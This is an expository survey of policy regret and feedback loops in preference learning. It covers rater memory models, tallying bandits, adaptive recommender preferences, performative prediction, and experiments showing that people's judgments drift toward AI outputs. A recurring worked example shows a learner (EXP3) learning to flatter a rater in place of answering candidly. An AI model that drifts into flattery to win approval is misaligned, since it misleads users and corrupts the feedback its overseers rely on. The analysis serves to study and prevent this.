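All these bounds need a state space small enough to list, which natural language doesn't have. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025), in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, extend the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to much larger problems. They replace the count of states with an Eluder-type condition, which limits how often a model that fits all past data can still be wrong about something new.

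### Reactions that change smoothly

A model sees what users type and click but not what they think. Arora allows for this by studying *partially observable* Markov games, where each player gets only signals of the underlying state. The main condition on the rater is that a small change in the learner's policy causes at most a proportionately small change in the reaction:

$$\big\lVert g(\cdot\mid\tau,\pi^{1:m})-g(\cdot\mid\tau,\nu^{1:m})\big\rVert_1 \;\le\; L\,\max_{i\le m}\big\lVert q_\tau(\pi^i)-q_\tau(\nu^i)\big\rVert_1 .$$

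Here $\tau$ is what the rater has seen so far in the conversation, and $g$ gives the probabilities of the rater's responses after the $m$ most recent policies, which are $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^m$ in one case and $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^m$ in the other. The term $q_\tau(\pi)$ gives the probabilities of the learner's next reply under $\pi$, as they look to someone who has seen $\tau$. (Arora calculates $q_\tau$ as if the rater followed some fixed reference behaviour. Otherwise the condition on the rater's behaviour would depend on that same behaviour.)

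The flattered rater from the earlier sections meets this condition on average. Once used to an assistant that flatters with probability $p$, this rater approves of a candid answer with probability $0.8-0.6p$. If $p$ rises by 0.05, the probabilities of flattery and candour each change by 0.05, so the learner's distribution changes by 0.1 in total. The rater's probabilities of approval and disapproval each change by 0.03, or 0.06 in total, so $L=0.6$ is enough. No finite $L$ works for a rater who tolerates flattery in up to 30% of answers and loses all trust beyond that.

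Like consistency, smoothness has the weakness that it excludes distrust that spreads from recipes to medicine. If two policies look the same at some point in the conversation, the right-hand side is zero, so the rater must react to both the same way.

Arora also assumes that reactions are stationary, that the true model of the rater and the world is among the learner's candidates, and that a short run of observations is enough to expose errors in the learner's model of the world. If a user's trust is part of the hidden state, a loss of trust has to show in the user's behavior within a few turns. A user who quietly stops trusting the assistant but keeps clicking thumbs-up would violate this last assumption.

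### One policy at a time

Arora's algorithm divides the conversations into epochs and keeps to one policy in each.

1. It fits a model of the world and the rater to all the data so far, and keeps every candidate model that fits nearly as well as the best one.
2. Among the remaining candidates, it looks for the policy and model that together predict the highest reward.
3. It runs that policy for $m-1$ warm-up conversations and discards the data, so that the rater has settled.
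4. It continues with the policy for at most $2^e$ conversations in epoch $e$. After each one, it checks how well the chosen model explains the data, and it ends the epoch if that model has fallen too far behind the best fit.
5. It adds the data to the record and starts the next epoch.

The warm-up serves the same purpose as discarding labels in mini-batching, but with far fewer scheduled changes. If the test never ends an epoch early, a million conversations take about 20 epochs, compared with about 7,400 updates under mini-batching with $m=10$.

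Such long epochs would be dangerous without the test in step 4. The learner picks a policy that looks good under a favourable model, and that model may be wrong about a new kind of policy. Arora shows that without a test, the learner can keep using one bad policy for a number of conversations proportional to $T$.

Suppose the model predicts 90% approval but the policy gets only 50%. Each rating then reduces the model's log-likelihood relative to the truth by about 0.51 on average. If the threshold were 20, the test would end the epoch after about 40 ratings, with about 16 fewer approvals than predicted. If the model predicted 52%, the test would take about 25,000 ratings, but the shortfall would be only 0.02 approvals per rating, or about 500 in total.

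Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\, d_E\, T} + mH\log T .$$

$d_E$ is an Eluder dimension, and $\bar\beta_T$ measures how far a model may fall behind the best fit before the learner drops it. The memory bound $m$ affects both terms. It appears explicitly in the second, which is small, and it enters the leading term through $\bar\beta_T$, which contains a term proportional to $m$. With long memories, the leading term therefore grows like $\sqrt{mT}$. Mini-batching's bound grows like $m^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is worse once $T$ is much larger than $m$, if the other factors stay fixed.

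Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on regret of $\sqrt{d_E T}$ in general. In the hard example, the rater doesn't react at all, and the learner chooses among $d$ options, one of which succeeds slightly more than half the time and the others exactly half the time. So against smooth and stationary raters, reactions don't worsen the growth rate in $T$, though they may still increase regret through $H$ and $m$, on which Arora's two bounds depend differently.

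These theorems are about how much data the learner needs, not how much computing time. Step 2 requires planning under partial observability, which is intractable in general even when the model is known, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithms search an exponentially large set of policies. Nobody could run either method as written on a full-size language model.

### Memory that fades

A sharp cut-off after $m$ conversations is an odd picture of human memory, and Arora has a version without one. The rater carries an impression $z_t$, a list of numbers that each new policy shifts slightly:

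$$z_t = \gamma z_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\phi(\pi^t).$$

The term $\phi(\pi^t)$ describes the current policy, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rater's old impression that remains after each conversation. The rater's response must depend smoothly on the current impression, $z_t$. After $k$ conversations under the same policy, the impression is within $2\gamma^k$ of the value it will settle at.

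The algorithm is the same except that $\lceil \log(2T)/(1-\gamma)\rceil$ replaces $m$. If old impressions lose half their weight every ten conversations, $\gamma$ is about 0.933, and with a million conversations the replacement value is 217. In the previous section, 67 was enough for the same rate of fading because an error of 0.01 per round was acceptable there, while here the error has to be about one in a million.

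A person satisfies this condition only if every impression, however strong, loses a fixed share of its strength with each conversation. How impressions fade after many conversations matters more than how much they fade early on. If the effect of an impression instead shrank in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ conversations, it would fall to 0.01 after 100 conversations but take a million to reach one in a million.

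### Competing with behaviour that adapts

All these guarantees compare the learner with a single policy held from start to finish. A good assistant may need to change its behaviour, for example by going back to short answers after a complaint. To allow for such changes, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, define *repeated policy regret*. It compares the learner with policies that can respond to what has happened so far and change how they respond over time, with the other players reacting to the comparison policy throughout.

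They illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Liu and colleagues' version, two players who keep external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round. *Tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, earns 0.6 a round against itself. It has linear external regret but sublinear repeated policy regret.

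Liu and colleagues prove that sublinear repeated policy regret is impossible in general unless three conditions hold.

- The comparator's strategy may change only by a sublinear total amount. Otherwise it could match a long series of coin tosses that no learner can predict.
- The comparator must have imperfect recall, meaning that it can't respond in an arbitrarily different way to every history. No two rounds have the same full history, so perfect recall would let a fixed strategy do something new in every round.
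- The opponents must have imperfect recall too, or a first impression could last forever.

Opponents don't have to change slowly for low regret to be possible, although one of Liu and colleagues' algorithms requires it.

A short memory in raters is not enough to make faster learning possible. A rater might remember only the last exchange, and judge strictly if the last answer was bad or if they judged strictly last time. One bad answer in the first round makes this rater strict for good, because each strict judgement leads to the next. In the terms of the previous section, the memory bound is infinite, because the learner's first action never stops mattering. Liu and colleagues show that passing information along in this way can make sublinear regret impossible even when players remember only one round.

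They therefore require memory to decay exponentially. If the last $\ell$ rounds are the same, then changing everything before them may change the probability of any action $a$ only by a limited factor:

$$1-\gamma^{\ell+1} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a\mid \text{one distant past, same } \ell \text{ rounds})}{\pi(a\mid \text{another distant past, same } \ell \text{ rounds})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\ell+1}} .$$

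With $\gamma=0.5$ and nine identical recent rounds, the factor is at most about 1.001. The grudge-holder fails the condition even at $\ell=0$, because they are certain to be strict after some histories and never strict after others. A rater who meets the condition must always have some chance of forgiving, so they can't hold an unconditional grudge.

How large a chance depends on $\gamma$, and the theorem for Liu and colleagues' simplest efficient algorithm needs $\gamma \le 1/8$ when there are two players. At $\ell=0$, no history can then change an action's probability by more than a factor of 8/7. A rater who is in a generous mood 80% of the time after one history must be in one at least 77% of the time after any other. That describes someone who hardly reacts. (The theorem also concerns a weaker, local version of the regret, in which the comparator departs from the learner's strategy in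 one round at a time.)

Another of their algorithms minimises the full version but assumes that opponents change their strategies slowly. If the total change is fixed, halving its bound on regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. Both algorithms also use the opponent's complete strategy after each round, including how it would have acted after other histories, but a rating reveals only one reaction.

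### Reactions to how often something happened

People tire of some things and grow to like others. A simple way to model both is to make an option's reward depend only on how often the learner has used it. Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016) studied such a model in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, motivated by workers who may get better at a repeated task or lose interest in it. They assume that each worker's performance either only improves or only declines.

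In *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021) let an option's reward rise with use and then fall. While the reward is rising, each use must increase it by no more than the previous use did. They developed the model for dividing money among communities, but it could also describe a style of answer that users come to appreciate and eventually find stale. Standard algorithms, including several for changing environments, do badly in this setting because they stop choosing an option that starts poorly before it has had time to improve.

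Lindner and colleagues' algorithm compares styles by the highest total score each could still earn, given the shape of its curve. Suppose a new style now scores 0.30, its last use added 0.01, and 1,000 rounds remain. The gains can't get larger, so at best the score rises by 0.01 per use until it reaches the maximum of 1, for a total of about 976. A familiar style with a steady score of 0.60 would earn 600, so the learner continues with the new one. If the new style has reached only 0.40 with 900 rounds left, and its last use added 0.0001, it could earn at most about 400. The familiar style would earn 540, so the learner drops the new one.

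The paper proves that policy regret is sublinear only when the learner sees rewards without noise. A thumbs-up is very noisy, and for noisy rewards the paper offers a heuristic without a guarantee. The model also assumes that users never forget, so a style they have tired of never recovers, however long the assistant avoids it.

*Tallying bandits* model forgetting by counting only an action's uses in the last $m$ rounds, including the current one. The flattered rater is an example with $m=2$, except in the first round. Candour gets 0.2 if it wasn't used in the previous round and 0.8 if it was, while flattery gets 0.9 and 0.5 respectively.

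*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* compares the learner with the best possible sequence of actions instead of the best constant action. The difference can be large for people who dislike repetition. Suppose an assistant tells two kinds of joke, and a joke has a loss of 1 if it is the same kind as the previous one and 0 otherwise. Over $T$ jokes, alternating has a total loss of 0, while telling the same kind every time has a total loss of $T-1$. Yet repeating one kind has no policy regret against constant actions, because always telling the other kind would have the same total loss.

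With $K$ options, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret against the best sequence is of order $mK\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, and proves that no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{mKT}$. The learner benefits because it only has to estimate $mK$ average losses. But the proven constant is so large that, even with two options and $m=10$, the upper bound is vacuous until $T$ passes half a billion.

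Counting every use in the window equally is still unrealistic, since people remember yesterday better than last month. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) lets recent uses count for more and finds that this makes the problem intractable. With suitable weights, each of the roughly $2^m$ patterns of past use can have a different loss, and a learner may have to try them all. Arora's fading memory avoids this because the rater's response is smooth and the comparator is a single policy. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, allow any response to the weighted count and compare the learner with every possible sequence.

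They restore tractability with *repeated exposure optimality*, which requires some option that, once people are used to it, does better than any option under any recent history. Regret against the best sequence is then of order

$$\sqrt{KT} + (m+M)K$$

up to logarithms, where $M$ is the learner's upper bound on the unknown $m$. Memory adds to the regret here instead of multiplying it. The algorithm repeats each option until its effect has settled, averages the scores after that, drops options that are clearly worse, and repeats the process with longer runs. In simulations based on darts and motor-racing data, it did better than both EXP3 and a mini-batched version of EXP3.

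The evidence for the condition comes from motor skills. Darts players are less accurate on their first throw, and basketball players need several free throws to settle in. Taste may work differently. The flattered rater doesn't quite satisfy the condition, because flattery straight after candour scores 0.9, above candour's settled score of 0.8. Malik and colleagues allow such a gap but add it to the regret bound for every round, which weakens the guarantee by 0.1 per round. Their algorithm would still find candour, because it compares settled scores, which are 0.8 for candour and 0.5 for flattery.

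Malik and colleagues also prove that without knowing some upper bound $M$ smaller than $T$ on how long people remember, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even when repeated exposure optimality holds exactly. The learner can't safely discover this bound from the data, so a developer has to get it from another source.

### Is the rater just a state?

Someone trained in reinforcement learning might object that policy regret is unnecessary. A rater with finite memory can be written as part of the state in a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of one agent acting in an environment. The state records the last $m$ actions, the learner looks for the policy with the highest long-run reward, and the usual theory of these processes applies.

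The objection is correct for stationary raters with finite memory. The flattered rater needs only two states, "last answer candid" and "last answer flattering", and a reinforcement learner that included them would learn to be candid. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* also notes that regret against the best sequence is the same measure that reinforcement learning uses. But the objection can't defend the guarantees for preference learning from the earlier sections, because they include no such state. Adding one means accepting that the learner should be held responsible for the reactions it causes.

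The translation also produces a very large number of states. Ten options and a memory of 20 rounds give $10^{20}$ states, and the regret of general-purpose methods grows with that number. Better algorithms can't avoid this problem without more assumptions. In one counterexample, the rater approves only if the previous $m-1$ answers spell out a secret code. With two kinds of answer and $m=30$, the learner has to search through about 537 million possible codes. A learner that competes only with constant behaviour avoids this search, because it needs just one settled score per option. This is a weaker goal than solving the whole decision process, but it makes long memories manageable.

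If the rater also changes for reasons unrelated to the learner (exogenous drift), the rewards attached to each state change, and the learner can't treat the rater as one fixed decision process. Mini-batching still has a guarantee in that case.

### Are worst-case raters too pessimistic?

The opposite objection is that ordinary people don't behave like the adversaries in these proofs. They don't recalculate a learner's probabilities in order to defeat it, or hide a good option behind a specially designed random walk. If so, the $T^{2/3}$ rate may be far too pessimistic.

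*Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* (2019) shows that when rewards only fall with use, regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms, the same order as when rewards never change. Users who simply tire of things therefore need not slow learning down. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also found that external and policy regret do not conflict when the other player is a stable learner, at least for short-term reactions.

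But policy regret is worth measuring even if raters aren't hostile. The flattered rater remembers only one answer, reacts the same way every time, changes smoothly with the assistant's average behaviour and fits the tallying model after the first round. This is about as friendly as an adaptive adversary gets, yet EXP3 still learns to flatter because it has the wrong target. The objection does have force when the question is how fast a learner can approach the right target, because pessimism about people affects that speed.

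Real raters probably react to the learner and also drift for other reasons. The $\sqrt{T}$ bounds for smooth, consistent and tallying raters all assume stationary reactions, so they don't cover a user whose tastes also shift with the news. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound allows such drift, but it describes the worst case. Milder drift might cause much less regret, though how much less is an open question.

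## What can be guaranteed when people's choices depend on what they chose before?

Most of the theorems in the previous sections assume limits on how long or how sharply raters react, but don't describe how a taste forms. Research on recommender systems offers more specific models. Someone who picks cooking videos for a month may come to like them more, so what the learner offers in the first week can affect what they pick in the fourth. In the model closest to preference learning, regret can be sublinear even though users never forget a choice. This is possible because regret compares the learner only with outcomes it could produce regardless of what the user had picked before.

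### Menus and memory

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender (the learner) and a single user. There are $n$ items, and each round goes as follows.

1. The learner shows a menu $K_t$ of $k$ items.
2. The user picks one of them. The probability of picking item $i$ is $f_i(v_t)\big/\sum_{j\in K_t} f_j(v_t)$, where $f_i$ is the item's *preference score*.
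3. The user's *memory vector* $v_t$, which records the share of past picks that went to each item, takes in the new pick.
4. The learner receives a reward for the item picked, such as advertising revenue.

The learner doesn't know the functions $f_i$, but they never change, so all drift in the user's preferences comes from the user's past picks, which the menus shape. The learner's rewards may change arbitrarily. When a menu has two items, the user makes a pairwise comparison, and the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log f_i$. Unlike in RLHF, the learner earns whatever the picked item is worth to the platform, which may have little to do with how satisfied the user is.

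Suppose a user has picked cooking videos seven times, sport twice and politics once, so their memory is $v = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. If each score is two thirds plus one third of the item's share of memory, the scores are 0.90, 0.73 and 0.70. From a menu of cooking and politics, the user picks politics with probability $0.70/(0.90+0.70)$, or 44%. If they do, their memory becomes $(7/11, 2/11, 2/11)$, and the probability that they pick politics from the same menu next time rises to 45%.

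Under *uniform memory*, every pick counts equally forever, so an established taste becomes harder to change as rounds accumulate. If cooking makes up 70% of memory after ten rounds, the user must pick something else 4 times in a row to bring it down to half. After a million rounds, the user must do so 400,000 times in a row.

In a later paper, Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, let old picks fade:

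$$v_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}\,\mathbf{1}[i_s=i]}{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}},$$

where $i_s$ is the pick in round $s$. With $\gamma = 1$ this is uniform memory. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the latest pick makes up about a tenth of memory however long the history is, and the effective memory horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is ten picks.

### Outcomes that are always within reach

A recommender can't make anyone pick a particular video. If it put the same video in every menu of two, even a user who liked all videos equally would pick that video only half the time. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the learner with distributions over items, such as 40% cooking, 30% sport and 30% politics.

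Some distributions are out of reach at a given moment. The 2024 paper gives a simple test. When the user's memory is $v$, the learner can produce a distribution $x$ by mixing menus if and only if, for every item,

$$\mu_i = k\,\frac{x_i/f_i(v)}{\sum_j x_j/f_j(v)} \le 1.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a weighted share of the menus in which item $i$ has to appear, so it can't exceed 1. For the user above, the 40–30–30 split is feasible because it requires values of about 0.69, 0.64 and 0.67, but a 60–20–20 split would require an impossible 1.09 for cooking.

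The comparator in their main results is the best distribution that passes this test for *every* possible memory. They call these distributions "everywhere instantaneously realizable" (EIRD). In the example, no such distribution gives cooking more than 44%. The limiting case is a user whose memory is half sport and half politics. Cooking then scores 0.67, while sport and politics each score 0.83, so the user picks cooking 44% of the time even if the learner puts it in every menu.

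This restriction makes sublinear regret possible with unlimited memory. In the earlier impossibility proof, the comparator did better because the environment would have reacted differently to it from the first round. A distribution in the EIRD set doesn't have this advantage, because the learner can start producing it after any history and its expected reward doesn't depend on that history. External regret and policy regret against this set are therefore the same. The learner still has to find out which distribution has the highest expected reward and which menus produce it.

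The drawback is that the comparator is weaker. Suppose that only cooking videos give a reward. If the learner always shows cooking beside one of the other two, chosen at random, the user will eventually pick cooking 53% of the time, because each pick raises cooking's score. A learner that keeps this rate at 44% has no regret against the EIRD set, but its reward in every round is about nine points lower than it could be.

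Agarwal and Brown defend the choice partly on grounds of diversity. They show that if every item's score stays above a high enough minimum, the EIRD set comes close to every distribution that spreads picks widely over the catalogue. A platform that already wants varied consumption would then give up little.

### Why a fixed mix of menus is too strong a comparator

The best fixed distribution over menus is a more obvious comparator and resembles the constant policies of earlier sections. Agarwal and Brown prove that, under uniform memory, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret against this comparator, even if the learner knows the user's scoring functions exactly.

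In their example, each menu has two items, and the three important items are $a$, $b$ and $c$. The user likes $b$ more each time they pick it, and the same is true of $c$, but picking $b$ more often makes them like $a$ less. For the first two thirds of the game, $a$ and $b$ each give a small reward and the other items give none. After that, either all rewards stop, or $c$ starts to give a large reward, $b$ gives none and every other item carries a penalty.

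A learner that hedges by often showing $c$ early on loses an amount proportional to $T$ if $c$ never gives a reward. A learner that doesn't hedge shows $a$ and $b$ almost all the time, so about half of the user's memory is $b$ and almost none is $c$. If the minimum score is 0.01, the user then picks $c$ over $b$ only about 2% of the time when $c$ starts giving rewards. If the learner had shown $b$ and $c from the beginning, the user would pick $c$ half the time. The effect of the early choices fades too slowly for the learner to catch up in the last third of the game.

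### Rates for long and short memories

Agarwal and Brown's guarantees depend on how long the user's memory is and what shape the scoring functions have. Ignoring logarithms and the number of items, the main results are:

| Memory horizon | Scores | Comparator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | smooth | EIRD set | $T^{3/4}$ |
| $T^c$ | smooth | EIRD set | $T^{1-c/4}$ |
| $T^c$ with $c<1$ | smooth and scale-bounded | nearly all distributions | $T^{1-c/2}+T^{1/2+c/2}$ |
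| Constant | scale-bounded | nearly all distributions | $T^{5/6}$, if rewards rarely change |
| Constant | smooth | EIRD set | linear for a very long time |

For a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round. The 2022 algorithm reached this rate by measuring scores at a few memories and extrapolating to all others, which works for functions such as low-degree polynomials. The 2024 algorithm needs only that scores be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in memory causes at most a proportionately small change in score, and that every score be at least $k/n$, a minimum the video example just meets.

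1. The learner shows a series of overlapping menus that all contain the same item, and estimates the other scores from how often each item wins compared with that one.
2. It discards distributions that it can't produce at the current memory.
3. A bandit algorithm picks a target from those that remain, and the learner shows menus that produce it.
4. When the user's memory has moved too far for the estimates to be reliable, the learner measures the scores again.

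Longer memories improve the rate here, unlike in mini-batching. With a horizon of 1,000 picks in a million rounds, $c$ is one half and the rate is $T^{7/8}$, or about 0.18 per round. Memory that changes slowly keeps the learner's estimates valid for longer, and a long history does no harm because the comparator's reward doesn't depend on history.

*Scale-bounded* scores roughly follow familiarity. For some minimum level $\lambda$ and factor $\sigma$, the score of item $i$ must lie within a factor of $\sigma$ of $(1-\lambda)v_i+\lambda$. This allows much more ambitious comparators. With 100 items, menus of two, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 2$, the learner can compete even with a distribution in which one item gets nearly 97% of the picks. The learner gradually moves the user's memory to wherever the rewards are highest. The best rate is again $T^{3/4}$, at $c = 1/2$. The guarantee fails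 with unlimited memory, because rewards could change late, when the user's taste shifts too slowly for the learner to adapt.

Without some such condition, it is hard to go beyond the EIRD set. A natural goal would be the best distribution the learner could sustain, meaning one it can still produce once the user's memory matches it, like the 53% of cooking picks above. Agarwal and Brown show that even a rough approximation of its reward is NP-hard to compute, including when rewards never change and the learner knows the scoring functions. Their proof encodes a graph problem in the user's preferences. Items stand for the points of a graph, and only one item gives any reward. That item's score grows with the number of points in the user's memory, provided that no two of them are connected. To make the user like the item as much as possible, the learner must find the largest set of unconnected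 points, which is a classic hard problem.

Learning can also fail when the user's memory is short. If old picks lose more than half their weight each round, the memory vector encodes the exact sequence of recent picks, and the user may react differently to each sequence. Agarwal and Brown construct users for whom the right items to show beside the rewarding one vary at random between sequences. The learner keeps encountering new sequences, so its regret is linear for any number of rounds up to about $n^{\log n}$.

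Scale-bounded scores help here too. The learner can treat "push item $i$" as one option for EXP3 and keep it for a long stretch, much as in mini-batching, each time showing item $i$ beside the least familiar items. But with a million rounds and a horizon of ten picks, each stretch lasts about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, so there is time for only about ten.

*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024) later recast the model as a control problem, with the memory vector as the state that the learner steers.

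### Retraining until nothing changes

Another line of research drops the user's memory and asks what happens when a whole population reacts to whichever model is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data that people generate under a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

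$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. In one version, a model predicts that an event will happen with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the true probability rises with the prediction, to $0.7+0.2\,\theta$. Retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. This model is stable because it predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimum is $\theta = 1/3$, which predicts 83% although the event happens only 77% of the time. This prediction is further from the true probability,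 but it makes the event easier to predict by moving its probability further from 50%. The average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model.

A stable model has zero external regret because no alternative would do better on the data the stable model produced. Policy regret instead evaluates each alternative on the data that alternative would have produced, and an optimal model has zero policy regret as long as people react only to the current model. In the earlier example, constant flattery is stable, while constant candour is optimal but not stable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, relates this setting to Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds.

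Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if people react weakly enough. This requires that the data shift by at most $\varepsilon$ times the change in parameters, with $\varepsilon$ smaller than a ratio that depends on the curvature of the loss. Under similar conditions, every stable model lies within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of every optimal one, so external regret may be a tolerable substitute for policy regret when reactions are weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when reactions are strong.

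*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition on how people react. It considers a random choice among all the models deployed by any deterministic algorithm with sublinear external regret. On the data those models produced, no single fixed model would have beaten this random choice on average by more than the algorithm's regret per round. A version of the theorem holds even when people react to the entire history of models.

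Their proof covers losses that the learner can calculate for any model once it has seen the data. One such loss is a reward model's error in predicting which answer raters will choose. Even if raters react to the learner, a reward model with low external regret will predict their choices about as well as any fixed reward model could have. This doesn't guarantee that raters will approve of the answers they end up with. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case a stable solution can have the highest performative risk of all.

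They also show why keeping old data can help. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. A learner that retrains only on the latest data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever, while one that retrains on all the data so far approaches one half, which is the optimum here. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two authors find stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments, again without assuming that people react smoothly.

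### Learning the optimum

To find an optimal model, the learner has to know how people would react to models it hasn't deployed. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures the learner by *performative regret*, the sum of $\mathrm{PR}(\theta_t)-\min_\theta \mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ over all rounds. This equals policy regret when people react only to the current model. In the coin example, the stable model adds about 0.004 to performative regret in every round, or about 4,200 over a million rounds, so retraining alone doesn't make it sublinear.

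Jagadeesan and colleagues' method extracts more information from each deployment than an ordinary bandit algorithm does. After deploying model A, the learner can calculate model B's loss on A's data. It doesn't know how the data would change under B, but if people react smoothly, the change is limited. Suppose B's loss on A's data is 0.30 and people's reaction to B could change that loss by at most 0.05. B's performative risk is then at least 0.25, so if A's is 0.20, the learner can rule out B without deploying it.

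Up to logarithms, the resulting regret is of order

$$\sqrt T + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

where $L_z$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. The number $d$ is at most about the number of parameters, and smaller when few models are nearly optimal. With $d = 10$ and $L_z\varepsilon = 1$, this is about 0.32 per round over a million rounds. If people react a hundredth as strongly, it falls to about 0.008. When the model shifts the data in a simple linear way, the rate improves to $\sqrt T$.

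Two things limit the use of this result in preference learning. If the loss is a user's disapproval, data collected under A don't show whether the user would have disapproved of B's answer, so the learner loses its main advantage. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which rules out both exogenous drift and users with memory. The video-watcher's reaction to a menu depends on past picks, so the same menu can get different reactions in January and June.

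### Training on what users pick

Some recent work applies these ideas to generative models trained on preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies a language model that generates the responses for its own next round of preference data, but the probability that people prefer one response to another stays fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues let the preferences change too.

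In their model, users pick from $K$ generated samples by a rule that reduces to Bradley–Terry for pairs, and the developer trains the next model on the picks. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the probability of output $x$ by a factor proportional to $e^{\tau\langle w_t,\varphi(x)\rangle}$. The vector $\varphi(x)$ describes the output's features, $w_t$ describes what users like, and $\tau$ sets how decisive they are. Users then drift towards the average features of what the model produces, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

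$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Suppose users slightly prefer terse answers to wordy ones, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but 90% of the model's answers are wordy. Let $\tau = 1$. If preferences stayed fixed, most answers would be terse after 22 rounds. If users' preferences instead move a tenth of the way towards the model's output each round ($\beta = 0.1$), users prefer wordy answers after two rounds, when 89% of answers are still wordy. From then on, users' preference for wordy answers makes the model wordier, which strengthens that preference.

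Wei and colleagues prove that when developers train only on users' picks, any output with a large enough head start in both the model and users' preferences takes over completely. If developers also mix in enough fixed reference data every round, the model and its users converge to the same outcome wherever they started, and the influence of early outputs fades geometrically. This resembles the fading memory that Arora requires for low policy regret in Markov games, but Wei and colleagues don't prove a regret bound.

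With $\tau = 1$, their theorem requires reference data to make up more than 99.7% of each training set. Their experiments suggest that much less is enough. They retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with $\tau = 5$, where the theorem would allow only about one user-picked image in ten billion. When 10% of the images were user-picked, all ten kinds of image stayed about equally common. When all the images were user-picked, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to more than 95%, and an initial preference for cats did the same for cats.

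The users in these experiments were simulated. In the main runs, their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, or at most 18% over the whole run, so the results mostly show a model adapting to its users. Wei and colleagues report that one output still takes over at other rates of drift, but the drift follows their formula, and the experiments don't test whether real people's tastes change this way.

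## Do real raters and users react to model outputs, and how long do the effects last?

Wei and colleagues had to assume how quickly users' tastes follow a model's output. Experiments with real people show that their judgments move towards what an AI system shows or argues. One conversation with a model instructed to persuade typically shifts political attitudes by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. Much of that shift fades within a month, but a small part can remain ten months later. The theorems depend on how a model's past outputs change a rater's judgments of its later ones, and none of these experiments measures quite that. They study related questions about political opinions, perception and trust.

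### A complete loop in the laboratory

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a small version of the preference-learning loop with real people.

1. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were truly sadder, but people called 53% of them sad.
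2. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers called 65% of new arrays sad.
3. Fifty new people judged 300 arrays, and after each answer they saw the network's. Beforehand they had called 49.9% of arrays sad. With the network, the figure rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

The people in step 3 gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they weren't simply copying it. The drift didn't occur in another group that saw human answers instead. Those answers were less lopsided than the network's, and people took them less seriously, changing their minds in 11% of disagreements with another person compared with 33% of disagreements with the network.

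This kind of drift can improve people's judgments. In a second task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm with a rightward bias made their estimates more biased, while an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

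These tasks have correct answers, which most preferences don't. The loop also ran only once, because nobody retrained the network on the answers from step 3.

### How far a conversation moves people

The largest experiments are about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue for assigned positions with nearly 77,000 British adults, who rated their agreement before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model. This implies that the conversation moved them roughly 10 points and the message roughly 7, so people also react when they only read a model's output.

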